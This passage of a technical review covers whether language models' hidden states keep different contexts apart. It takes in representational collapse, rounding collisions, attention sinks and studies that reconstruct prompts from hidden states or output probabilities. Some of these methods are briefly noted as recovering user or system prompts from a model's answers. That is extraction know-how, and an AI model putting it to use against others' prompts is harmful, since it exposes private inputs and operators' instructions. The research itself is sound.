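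In a larger test, however, NextLat's better summary of the future did not improve its predictions. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat's average benchmark score was 59.2, against 58.8 for ordinary training, but its perplexity on held-out web text was slightly worse. An ordinary transformer can apparently predict text well without its final state holding a complete belief.

### Looking back or carrying forward

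The two sides largely agree once we specify where the information must be. Attention in each layer reads the vectors that the previous layer produced, so later positions never read the state after the final layer. That state goes only to the output head and therefore only has to determine the next-token distribution. Later predictions depend on vectors in earlier layers, including the embeddings of the original tokens.

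A transformer can have nearly the same final state after 01 and 10, because when the next token arrives, it can attend to the earlier tokens to determine its place in the pattern. Training on later tokens requires the difference to remain somewhere in the hidden states across all layers and positions, but the token embeddings already guarantee this. Training must also produce layers that can find the difference when a prediction depends on it. A recurrent network cannot look back at earlier tokens, so its state must already contain the difference. If that state has several layers, the last one need not contain everything.

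In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained both transformers and GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, on sources with two hidden variables. They then fine-tuned the networks to make decisions for which only one of the variables mattered. Some information about the other variable affected neither the reward nor the next token. They measured how well a linear regression could recover this information before and after fine-tuning.

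In the harshest test, fine-tuning continued for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay. When the networks learned from labelled examples, the recoverable information fell to about 1% of its original level or less. When the objective instead penalised departures from the original model's predictions, transformers kept 64% of the information and GRUs kept practically all of it. Li and colleagues explain that the GRU could reproduce those predictions only if its state carried the full belief, while the transformer could recompute the belief from the context.

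Each of these long runs used only one random seed, and the fine-tuning no longer trained the networks on ordinary text prediction. The runs show how weight decay can remove a distinction once nothing in training depends on it. With 5,000 steps and no weight decay, transformers retained at least 57% under every objective, so removing the need for the information did not by itself erase it.

Large language models also seem to keep more information than they need to predict the next token. Li and colleagues report that Balcells and colleagues (2026) found this extra information in open language models reading sequences from unfamiliar hidden-state sources. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on three pairs of Qwen models, each pair being a model before and after post-training, and recovered the information from both versions. They used the layer where recovery worked best, so the result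 doesn't show that the final state contained the information.

### What next-token training guarantees about longer text

Cao and Vempala (2025) proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that minimising next-token loss can make a recurrent network's text hard to distinguish from real text over many tokens.

Their theorem concerns distinguishers, which are tests that read the beginning of a real text and the next k tokens, then output 0 or 1. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones, averaged over positions in the text. For example, if a network merged 01 and 10, a distinguisher could check whether the second token after 01 is a 1. That token is never a 1 in the data, but it would be a 1 in 37.5% of the network's continuations.

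The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a better model. Given a distinguisher d with advantage α, Cao and Vempala multiply the model's probability of each k-token continuation by e^(−αd), then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. This makes the continuations that d flags less likely. They show that doing this for successive blocks of text lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token, and that a moderately larger recurrent network can do the whole calculation.

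Therefore, if a moderately larger network can't lower the loss by ε²/(4k), no distinguisher up to the chosen size has an advantage above ε. For k = 10 tokens and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss can fall by this much only a limited number of times as networks grow, so a size chosen at random from a sufficiently wide range satisfies the condition with a probability of at least 90%. The argument doesn't require finding a distinguisher or knowing which differences it would detect.

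A simpler argument based on Pinsker's inequality already limits the advantage over k tokens to √(k × excess loss / 2) for any model. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token, the limit is 0.32 for ten tokens, but for 100 tokens it is 1, which is no restriction. Calculating this limit also requires the excess loss, which nobody knows for real text. Cao and Vempala's theorem instead compares the best losses of networks of different sizes, so it can apply even when the loss is far above the entropy of the data.

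The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss at the chosen size, which gradient descent may not do. The guaranteed network size is also large. For ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1, it is about a million times the size of the distinguisher, up to a constant factor. The running time can also grow exponentially with k.

The result concerns text, but it also has a consequence for states. In Cao and Vempala's networks, a set of "hidden nodes" stores everything from the past that can affect later outputs. If two contexts give these nodes the same values, the network generates continuations with the same probabilities after both. Suppose that some property of the next k tokens has a probability of a after one context and b after the other, and that each context accounts for a share w of all positions in the data. A distinguisher can look for the property after the first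 context and for its absence after the second. Its advantage is then exactly

w × |a − b|

whatever the network predicts. So if no distinguisher of this size has an advantage above ε, the network can't have merged two contexts for which w × |a − b| is larger than ε.

For the contexts 01 and 10 at the start of four-token texts, w is 1/12. The probability that the second token after the context is a 1 is 0 for one context and 0.75 for the other, so merging them would give the distinguisher an advantage of 0.0625. Long contexts are usually so rare that merging two of them could have no noticeable effect on the distinguisher's advantage or the average loss. The argument also doesn't show that a transformer's final state must keep differences that matter only later, because the transformer's later outputs don't depend on that state alone.

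### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers group contexts by what can follow them, using turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true state of a ride is its current intersection and its destination. Their sequence compression test checks whether the model continues two routes in the same way when they lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether the model treats routes differently when they lead to different states.

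As Teoh and colleagues describe the study, the transformers almost always predicted legal turns, but the street maps implied by their predictions were incoherent, with impossible street orientations and flyovers above other roads. Nearly perfect next-token accuracy did not ensure that the models tracked a ride's position consistently.

Teoh and colleagues later trained models for longer on random routes from the same dataset. All of them predicted legal turns 100% of the time on familiar kinds of rides, but other measures differed:

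| Model | Sequence compression | Valid new rides | Valid rides after random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% |
| True map | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

A compression score of 0.65 means that the ordinary model treated two equivalent routes differently in about a third of cases. It therefore kept unnecessary distinctions, whereas the counterexample with ACA and BCB shows how a final state can lack necessary ones. How often a model chooses legal turns is also a weak measure of prediction, since it can choose one every time and still give the possible turns the wrong probabilities.

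The scores measure what the models predict, so they don't show how far apart the hidden states are. Better compression also doesn't always come with better driving. A model trained to predict several tokens jointly scored only 0.32 on compression, but it completed 87% of rides with detours, slightly more than the ordinary model.

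## Long contexts and limited numerical precision

The taxi models could have tracked each ride better, since NextLat improved on ordinary training. But with a long enough context, a transformer may be unable to represent two contexts differently, even if different tokens follow them and doing so would lower the loss. Attention averages over the tokens so far, so a single token can lose influence as the context grows, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, rounding may erase its effect.

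### One more copy of the last token

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a context with the same context plus one more copy of its last token. For example, they might compare a row of ones followed by one zero with the same row followed by two zeros. They proved that, under certain conditions, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the row gets longer, and called this representational collapse.

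A single attention head shows why. Suppose the head gives every token the same weight, and copies a 1 from each "1" and a 0 from each "0". If the shorter context has n tokens, the averages for the two contexts are

1 − 1/n and 1 − 2/(n + 1)

For 10 tokens the two averages are 0.900 and 0.818, and for 1,000 tokens they are 0.999 and 0.998. For n tokens the difference is about 1/n, so it never reaches zero, which is consistent with the injectivity theorem. But language models often calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, the numbers it can store are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to exactly 1 when n is 1,023 or more.

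The proof extends this to unequal weights and many layers. Both contexts start with the same vector at the last position, because they end in the same token. With thousands of other tokens in the context, the extra copy gets only a small share of the attention and hardly changes the shares of the others. The first layer's outputs are therefore close, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

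The theorem needs three conditions:

- The contexts end in the same token. Each layer adds its output to the last position's existing vector, so different last tokens could keep the states apart.
- The vectors for all tokens stay within a fixed size.
- The effect of position on attention fades with distance. Otherwise, the extra token could change the scores of all earlier tokens by moving them one place further away.

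To show that the last condition matters, Barbero and colleagues give an example in which the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 for one context and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other. The total variation distance between the two sets of attention weights is 0.46 at every length. Rotary embeddings may not meet the condition either. Attention computes its scores from vectors called queries and keys, and the effect of rotary embeddings fades only for certain queries and keys. But in a simulation with one untrained layer, the states converged at similar lengths with rotary embeddings and with three alternatives.

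Two close numbers can round to different values if a rounding boundary lies between them. For example, 1.4999 rounds to 1 and 1.5001 rounds to 2. If two states with 4,096 coordinates differ by a hundredth of a rounding step in every coordinate, about 41 coordinates will round differently. Floating-point formats also space small numbers more closely than large ones. If the head copied a 1 from each "0" instead, its averages would be 1/n and 2/(n + 1), which would stay distinct until the model added them to something larger.

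States that are close but unequal can also raise the loss. Suppose the model must output the number of zeros in a context, and the correct answers for the two contexts don't overlap. If R‖h₁ − h₂‖ has fallen to 0.4, the distance bound derived earlier implies that the two predictions differ by at most 0.1 in total variation distance. The average error on the two contexts is then at least 0.4 nats. A head whose rows have larger norms could compensate, but no fixed head can do so at every context length.

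### Copying and counting

Barbero and colleagues measured the collapse in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it how many 1s a sequence contained, then repeated the question with one more 1 at the end of the sequence. By about 50 repeated digits, the difference between the final-layer states was near the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits were random.

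One remedy is to break up long repetitions with other tokens. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated. Barbero and colleagues also recommend sliding-window attention, as in Gemma 2, which limits how many recent tokens a layer averages over. Lower precision would make the collapse occur in shorter contexts.

They tested a larger model, Gemini 1.5, in two ways. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. In the counting tests, Gemini added up ones, counted ones in two kinds of digit sequence, and counted occurrences of "car" in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

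These failures are weaker evidence of collapse than the measurements in Gemma. Gemini 1.5's most common answer in the counting tests was 100, which suggests it was estimating. In the copying test, it did much better after a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. A hint can't restore lost information, so the model must still have had the zero somewhere and failed to attend to it. Gemini 1.5 is also a 2024 model, and current models may fail at different lengths.

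Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of early tokens by counting routes through the network. With a causal mask, a three-layer transformer has one route from the last position to the final state, but 66 from the position ten places before it. They call the resulting loss of influence for late tokens over-squashing. But their formula gives only an upper limit on each token's influence and treats the attention weights as fixed.

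### A few changed tokens among many

The copying test doesn't quite fit the theorem about repeated tokens, because the question came after the digits. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result that covers it. They compare two contexts with the same length and the same last token that differ elsewhere. For any ε above zero, there is a δ above zero such that if the contexts differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's predicted probabilities for each possible next token differ by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the context.

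Changing one token in a context of n tokens changes only 1/n of the context, so at some length the change must stop having a noticeable effect on the prediction. This theorem requires only that the position vectors stay within a fixed size and that the model's functions are continuous. It holds even if the effect of position doesn't fade with distance.

The causal mask makes the proof harder. If the first token changes, the next few states may change a lot, because each of them averages over only a few tokens. Pasten and colleagues show that the positions where states change a lot remain a small share of a long context from one layer to the next.

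The context length at which this limit matters depends on how strongly the model attends to the changed token. Suppose that token's attention score in a single head is 10 higher than every other token's. Softmax then gives it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight as any other token. It receives 96% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, and its share falls below 1% only after about 2.2 million tokens. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that reliably distinguishes ordinary documents that differ by one word. The limit matters at shorter lengths when the changed token doesn't score much higher than the others, as in a long row of digits.

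Continuity also limits which patterns one model can learn. Pasten and colleagues say that a transformer eventually learns an infinite sequence if, from some length onwards, it always gives the correct next token the highest probability by a fixed margin. If a transformer has learned the sequence of only zeros, then by continuity it must also predict 0 in any long sequence with a small enough proportion of ones, even where a 1 should come next. It therefore can't learn a repeating pattern of k − 1 zeros and a 1 if k is large enough. They call this effect isolation. So no single transformer of this kind can eventually learn every periodic sequence, although for any finite set of them, some transformer can learn them all.

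Learning these patterns would reduce the loss only slightly anyway. If k is 1,000, a model that ignores the pattern and always assigns probability 0.001 to a 1 has an excess loss of about 0.008 nats per token.

Pasten and colleagues tested continuity by changing some digits in a row of 190 zeros. Changing one digit didn't change any model's most likely next token. But zero is still the sensible continuation of 189 zeros and a stray 1, so this result doesn't show that the models represented the two rows identically. Changes had the most effect near the end of the row and almost none near the start.

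A test with 100 Python functions is more relevant because the correct answers differed. Each function had a valid version and one with a syntax error caused by a single token, such as "for" in place of "=". Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two versions for 21% of the functions, and Microsoft's Phi-4 for none. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, still failed to distinguish at least 20% of the pairs. Larger Gemma 3 models did better than smaller ones, so some of the failures probably reflect a lack of skill at finding errors.

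They also had models continue periodic patterns with periods of up to 40. Llama-2-7B succeeded up to a critical period and failed on longer ones, though showing it more repetitions raised this limit. Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B showed no such limit in this range. The theorem implies that every model of this kind has a limit, but doesn't give the period at which it occurs.

The theorem does not apply to some designs. One multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the context length. In a context of n tokens, a token whose score was 2 higher than the others' before this scaling then gets n² times as much weight as any of them. Its share of the attention is 99.9% when n is 1,000, and rises with length. In the test with zeros, this change made models much more sensitive, although the test counted changed predictions, not correct ones. Letting the number of reasoning steps grow with the input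 may also avoid the theorem's limit, but whether it does for this kind of transformer is unsettled.

### Attention to the first token

Trained models may also have a way to limit excessive averaging. Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. This pattern is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that it prevents over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes states too similar. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the vector copied from the marker was very short, so the head adds almost nothing to the existing states when it attends mostly to the marker.

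Over-mixing can take two forms. In rank collapse, the states at all positions within one context approach their average as the number of layers grows. In representational collapse, the states at the last two positions of a context whose last token is repeated approach each other as the context gets longer. Because of the causal mask, the state at the second-to-last position is identical to the final state of the context without the extra copy, so this is the same collapse as in the 2024 theorem.

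Rank collapse is the stronger condition. If the combined distance of all the states from their average is less than Δ/2, the last two must be less than Δ apart. The reverse doesn't hold, because the last two states can coincide while the others remain spread out. Rank collapse is also less realistic because it mainly occurs in simplified transformers without nonlinear steps.

Several findings fit the idea that sinks limit mixing. The table shows the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models whose average attention to the first token is at least 80%.

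| Model | Layers | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token contexts and became common with longer ones. In a test on Gemma 7B, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked how this affected the model's states at other positions. The effect spread much further when they left out the start marker.

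This last result shows that attention sinks have a mixed effect on the separation of contexts. They keep the positions within one context from blending together, but they also reduce the effect of a changed word on later states, including the final one. The causal mask makes the start marker's state the same in every context, so a head with 80% of its attention on the marker has only 20% left for the tokens that make contexts different. Sinks may therefore preserve information at the positions where it first appears without bringing more of it to the last position.

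The evidence that sinks exist because they prevent over-mixing is mostly correlational. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from a model trained to expect it at the start of every context, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows how much the model relied on the marker, but not why. A model trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as its sink.

### More contexts than states

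Some collisions are unavoidable whatever the model does with its attention. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65536 possible states. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token added to a context multiplies the number of possible contexts by about 2^16.97. At 3,862 tokens, there are still fewer possible contexts than states. At 3,863 tokens, there are about 16,000 times as many contexts as states, so some contexts must share a state.

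The injectivity theorem avoids this limit only because it assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, no architecture, training method or loss can give each of these contexts its own state.

But almost all of these contexts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. At a loss of 2 nats per token, there are roughly e²ⁿ plausible texts of n tokens. For 3,863 tokens that is about 2¹¹¹⁴⁶, a tiny fraction of the number of states. Plausible texts outnumber the states only beyond about 22,700 tokens.

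Even then, the count doesn't imply that anyone would find a collision. If texts were spread evenly over the possible states, we would have to compare about 2³²⁷⁶⁸ of them before expecting one. Real models don't spread texts evenly, and two long rows of the same digit can end up with nearly identical states at a tiny fraction of this length. Whether ordinary texts collide depends on how the model assigns texts to states, so we can't determine it from the count alone.

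The limit also applies only to a single vector. Even if the final state cannot store an early token, attention can still retrieve that token from its own position.

Rounding during the calculation can also make different contexts indistinguishable. In bfloat16, repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing the total at 256, because the next number the format can store is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) uses this effect to prove that some contexts cannot be told apart. One input is a long run of one token followed by a long run of another, and the second input is the same except that the boundary between the runs moves by one place. If the runs are long enough, every transformer of the type studied gives the two inputs identical outputs at all positions except the one that changed.

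The required length is 9 × 2ᵖ tokens, where p is the number of bits a format stores for the digits after the leading one:

| Format | p | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 2 | 36 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 3 | 72 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 1,152 |
| 32-bit | 23 | 75 million |

These lengths don't carry over directly to language models because Park and colleagues assume no causal mask and no position vectors. They also assume that numbers are added from left to right and rounded after each addition, but many chips use 32 bits for such sums even when they store the results in 16. They also prove that with up to 6 × 2ᵖ − 2 tokens, or 766 in bfloat16, floating-point transformers can compute any function that treats all positions alike. So rounding alone doesn't prevent a suitably built transformer from telling short contexts apart.

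### Measured margins

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (November 2025), Mikael von Strauss measured how close trained models come to collisions. The theory uses the separation margin m, the smallest distance between the states of any two contexts in a finite set. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two states can meet. This bound can't be raised, because moving the two closest states to their midpoint shifts each by exactly m/2 and makes them collide.

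This gives a simple condition for rounding. Suppose we round every coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step s. Each coordinate moves by at most s/2, so a state with d coordinates moves by at most √d × s/2. Rounding can't create a collision if

s < m/√d

With 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, so any step smaller than 1/64 of the margin is safe.

Von Strauss started with 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages and compared their last-position states in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 8 billion. No two texts had identical states in any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only pairs of states within 0.01 of each other were in early layers.

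Von Strauss measured the margin as the 1st percentile of the distances from each state to its nearest neighbour, so that a single unusual pair wouldn't determine the result. The raw margins grew with depth, but mainly because the vectors got longer. When divided by the states' average length, the margins stayed roughly constant across layers. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of the growth in distance Nikolaou and colleagues found was a change of scale. The LLaMA models had larger normalised margins than the Qwen models, and models within a family had similar margins regardless of size.

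As a second measure, von Strauss divided the distance between each pair of texts' states by the number of positions at which their tokens differed. The smallest such ratio over all pairs is the lower Lipschitz constant, which von Strauss estimated using the 1st percentile of the ratios from 50,000 random pairs.

As contexts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the normalised margins stayed relatively stable, but the lower Lipschitz constants fell. Von Strauss concludes that longer contexts make the models more contractive, meaning that they compress differences more. However, dividing by the number of positions where two contexts differ could produce much of this fall. Unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so if their states are always 1 apart, the ratio is about 0.06 for 16 tokens and 0.002 for 512. This wouldn't explain why the fall was larger in bigger models, but the result is not good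 evidence of representational collapse. A better test would change one token in contexts of increasing length, as in the experiments with Gemma.

Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measured both quantities throughout. The normalised margin stayed at about 0.20 ± 0.04 and the lower Lipschitz constant at about 0.002 ± 0.0003, close to their values before training. This fits the view that the architecture separates contexts even without the training loss. But the experiment used one small model, and random texts include few pairs like A and C, which have almost the same continuation. Training could have moved the representations of such pairs closer together without changing either figure.

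### Rounding states instead of weights

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits. Von Strauss instead rounded the hidden states. Rounding them to 8 bits also produced no collisions, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs out of at most about 5 billion, mostly in the deeper layers.

Rounding the weights changes the function that produces the states, while rounding the states can directly make different states identical. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 0.37, and two contexts give it the inputs 1.00 and 1.01. If we round the weight to 0.4, the outputs are 0.400 and 0.404, which still differ. If we keep the original weight and round the outputs to one decimal place, 0.370 and 0.3737 both become 0.4.

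Von Strauss's theory gives a further reason why small changes to the weights are harmless. For each layer, either some pair of contexts collides at every parameter setting, or the settings without collisions form an open, dense set. "Open" means that every such setting has a surrounding region that is also free of collisions, so rounding the weights finely enough causes none. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove any collision. Neither property rules out collisions caused by rounding the states after they are computed.

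The 4-bit rounding was also unusually coarse. Von Strauss chose one step size for each layer, equal to 2/15 of the largest coordinate in any state. If that coordinate is 100, the step is 13.3, and every coordinate between −6.6 and 6.6 becomes zero. A few extreme coordinates can therefore make most of the others round to zero. Von Strauss notes that using separate scales for different coordinates, or capping extreme values, could reduce this loss of information.

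According to the paper, the safety condition explains the results because the 8-bit step satisfies it and the 4-bit step violates it in the deeper layers. Satisfying the condition guarantees that no states collide, but violating it doesn't necessarily cause collisions, since rounding rarely moves two states by the full amount directly toward each other. The comparison also used the 1st percentile of the margins, so the closest pairs could violate the condition even at 8 bits.

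Von Strauss rounded the states after the model had finished running, so no later layer used the rounded values. If a model ran with rounded states, a collision at the last position in a middle layer might not be permanent, because attention could recover the difference from earlier positions, but a collision after the final layer would be.

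## Whether the separated information can be read back and used

Different ordinary texts still produce different hidden states when researchers round those states to 8 bits. This doesn't show that a decoder, or the model itself, can use the differences.

### Matching states token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, on their injectivity theorem. It reconstructs a prompt, and it needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. Because of the causal mask, the state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate first tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position.

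In example context A, after recovering "The capital of", the search looks for the one token that gives the observed fourth state when it follows those words. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens therefore takes at most T × V checks, which is about a million for 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary. An exhaustive search using only the last state would have to cover about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last state is enough in principle, but leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

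SIPIT still finds the correct token if the error in each observed state is less than half the separation margin of the candidates' states.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking 28 seconds each on average. About a tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so the method doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise, but if the search runs the same 4-bit model, rounding the weights causes no mismatch between the hidden states it compares.

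A perfect score doesn't show that the states hold the text in a convenient form. The same procedure would recover the text from the SHA-256 hashes of "The", "The capital", "The capital of" and so on, within the same number of checks, even though each hash looks random.

SIPIT's speed is better evidence of usable information than its perfect score, because hidden states help the search choose which candidate to try next and a hash would not. SIPIT uses gradients to make that choice. On the 4-bit models, it found each token after trying an average of about 60 of Mistral's 32,000 tokens, or about 270 of Llama's 128,000. On GPT-2 Small, recovery took 28 seconds with SIPIT and 3,890 seconds when Nikolaou and colleagues tried candidates in random order.

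The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) relied even more heavily on gradients. It replaced the unknown token's embedding with a free vector and adjusted that vector until the model's final-layer state matched the observed one. It then ran the model on the real tokens closest to the vector and accepted the first that reproduced the observed state. Like SIPIT, the method used the states at every position.

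On ten-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, the method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it checked up to 2,000 candidates per position. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5%. Since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, part of this improvement probably comes from simply trying more tokens. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

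The method failed most often on very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, and rarely on names, technical terms or digits. The embeddings of common tokens have many close neighbours, so a small error in the free vector leads to the wrong token. These failures were detectable, because the final mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with a wrong token than for correct ones. The states therefore contained the information needed to identify the missing tokens, but the search had not found them.

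### Reading prompts from probabilities

The output head preserves much more of the final state than its most likely token would suggest. For any two tokens i and j, dividing their softmax probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the tokens' rows in the head and h is the state after any final normalisation. Each ratio gives one linear equation for h. If h has d coordinates, d independent equations determine it completely. Someone who doesn't know the head's weights can still recover h up to a fixed linear map.

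*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported traces of distant words in next-token distributions. The researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the model's predictions before and after. The KL divergence shrank with distance from the changed word, but many bits of the 16-bit probabilities still differed. A change that hardly affects the loss can therefore still be detected in the exact probabilities.

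They then trained a decoder with 222 million parameters to write out a prompt from a single next-token distribution of Llama 2 7B. It recovered 27% of held-out instructions word for word, but only 10.5% of programming prompts and 6.3% of conversational prompts from other collections. It turned one question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into a similarly structured question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The decoder also needed almost the whole distribution, including the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

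Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the linear relation above to compress each distribution into a vector about as wide as the hidden state. This let them give a decoder the distributions from many successive steps of the model's answer. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that they recovered exactly. They trained the decoders only on instructions.

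| Distributions given to the decoder | Instructions | Programming prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% |

Nazir and colleagues suggest that some parts of a prompt affect the model's output only later in the answer. This fits the earlier argument that a transformer can leave information at earlier positions until later predictions require it. Some of the gain may simply come from answers repeating the prompt's words.

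Other recent methods use only the text of the answers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) studies how to recover a user's prompt from one answer and a system prompt from several answers. *PTP* (2026) defines the task as finding any prompt that would lead the model to give roughly the observed answer, so a method can succeed even if the original wording can't be recovered from that answer.

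### One vector from a next-token model

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, February 2026) found far less recoverable information in single vectors. Badger froze a trained model and gave a new decoder only the final-layer state at the last position. A learned linear map spread this vector over the decoder's input positions, and Badger trained the decoder to write out the original text. The decoder usually had the same size and design as the frozen model.

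The main test used 512-token pieces of web text with small transformers and small masked mixers, which combine positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention. For comparison, Badger also trained both designs as autoencoders, which learn to compress a text into one vector and reconstruct the text from it. The table shows the share of tokens that a new decoder recovered in the right position.

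| Training of the frozen model | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Autoencoding | 33.5% | 77.0% |

Next-token training did barely better than no training. Yet with texts of 256 tokens, the autoencoders reproduced 95.4% of tokens in the transformer and 99.6% in the mixer, so one vector can hold nearly all of a text of that length. Storage space is not the main obstacle even at 512 tokens, because the transformer's vector has 512 coordinates, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits each, while 512 tokens at 3 nats per token carry only about 2,200 bits.

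Badger repeated the test on larger language models that other developers had trained with over 1,000 times as much compute:

| Length of text | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| 64 tokens | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| 256 tokens | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 512 tokens | 5.6% | 5.3% |

These models are still small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

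By the injectivity theorem, the untrained transformer almost surely gives every text its own state, but the decoder recovered only 4.7% of the tokens from those states, presumably by guessing common ones. A low score therefore shows that this decoder didn't learn to extract the text, but the vector may still contain it.

The autoencoder results confirm that a new decoder can miss information. The original decoders, trained with the autoencoders, recovered 43.3% of tokens in the transformer and 91.8% in the mixer at 512 tokens, while the new ones recovered 33.5% and 77.0%. Badger considers this shortfall small. But autoencoder training favours vectors that are easy to decode, so a new decoder might miss more in an ordinary language model's vector.

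Badger doesn't dispute that different texts in a practical dataset get different vectors, but claims that nobody can find a good inverse with a reasonable amount of compute, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. According to Badger, predicting one token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, and the model can look those up directly. Training therefore does little to make the model put the rest of the text into the last vector.

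### Why some readers succeed and others fail

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, May 2026) compares two decoders of similar design on GPT-2, one trained on a single hidden state and the other on the states at all positions. The single-state decoder recovered 7.8% of tokens and no complete texts, while the all-position decoder recovered 99.8% of tokens and 94% of 32-token texts exactly.

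A trained decoder can work as well as a search if it receives the states at all positions. It then needs to recover only one token from each state, the one whose embedding entered the model at that position. A decoder that receives only the last state must recover every token from it, including those whose information arrived only through attention. Nikolaou et al. and Badger therefore tested very different tasks, and their results don't conflict.

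Morris and colleagues recovered 27% of prompts exactly from one distribution, even though it contains little more information than one state. Badger suggests that this was possible because their prompts were shorter and less varied. Badger's own results support the explanation about length, since recovery declined as texts got longer. To test the effect of variety, Badger used BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words. A decoder recovered 72.3% of tokens from 16-token mathematical web texts, compared with 40.2% for general web text. A decoder that has seen millions of similar prompts may be able to reconstruct another from little information.

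A single state is also much easier to match to its text when there is a list of candidates. Bell added random noise to middle-layer states in Mistral-7B and looked for the closest match among the states of 500 texts. Even when the noise changed the next-token distribution by about 7 nats, the closest state belonged to the right text 93–95% of the time. Choosing one of 500 texts takes only about 9 bits of information, far less than writing out a text, so a state can reliably identify a context even if a decoder can't reconstruct the context from it.

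### Directions that identify and directions that predict

A difference that identifies a context might lie in directions that the rest of the model does not use. To test this, Bell computed the gradient of the loss with respect to a middle-layer state for many texts. The 128 directions with the largest gradients, called the "sensitive directions" below, are those in which a small change to the state affects the loss most.

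Mistral-7B's states have 4,096 coordinates. If the 128 sensitive directions had no special role in separating contexts, they should contain about √(128/4096), or 18%, of the distance between neighbouring states. The measured share was close to this, and the shares across ten models were within 13% of the values the formula gives. The differences that identify a context appear to be spread over the whole state, not strongly concentrated inside or outside the sensitive directions.

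Bell then deleted parts of the state in Mistral-7B and ran the remaining layers. Deleting the component in the sensitive directions changed the prediction by a median of 0.065 nats, while deleting everything else changed it by 5.29 nats.

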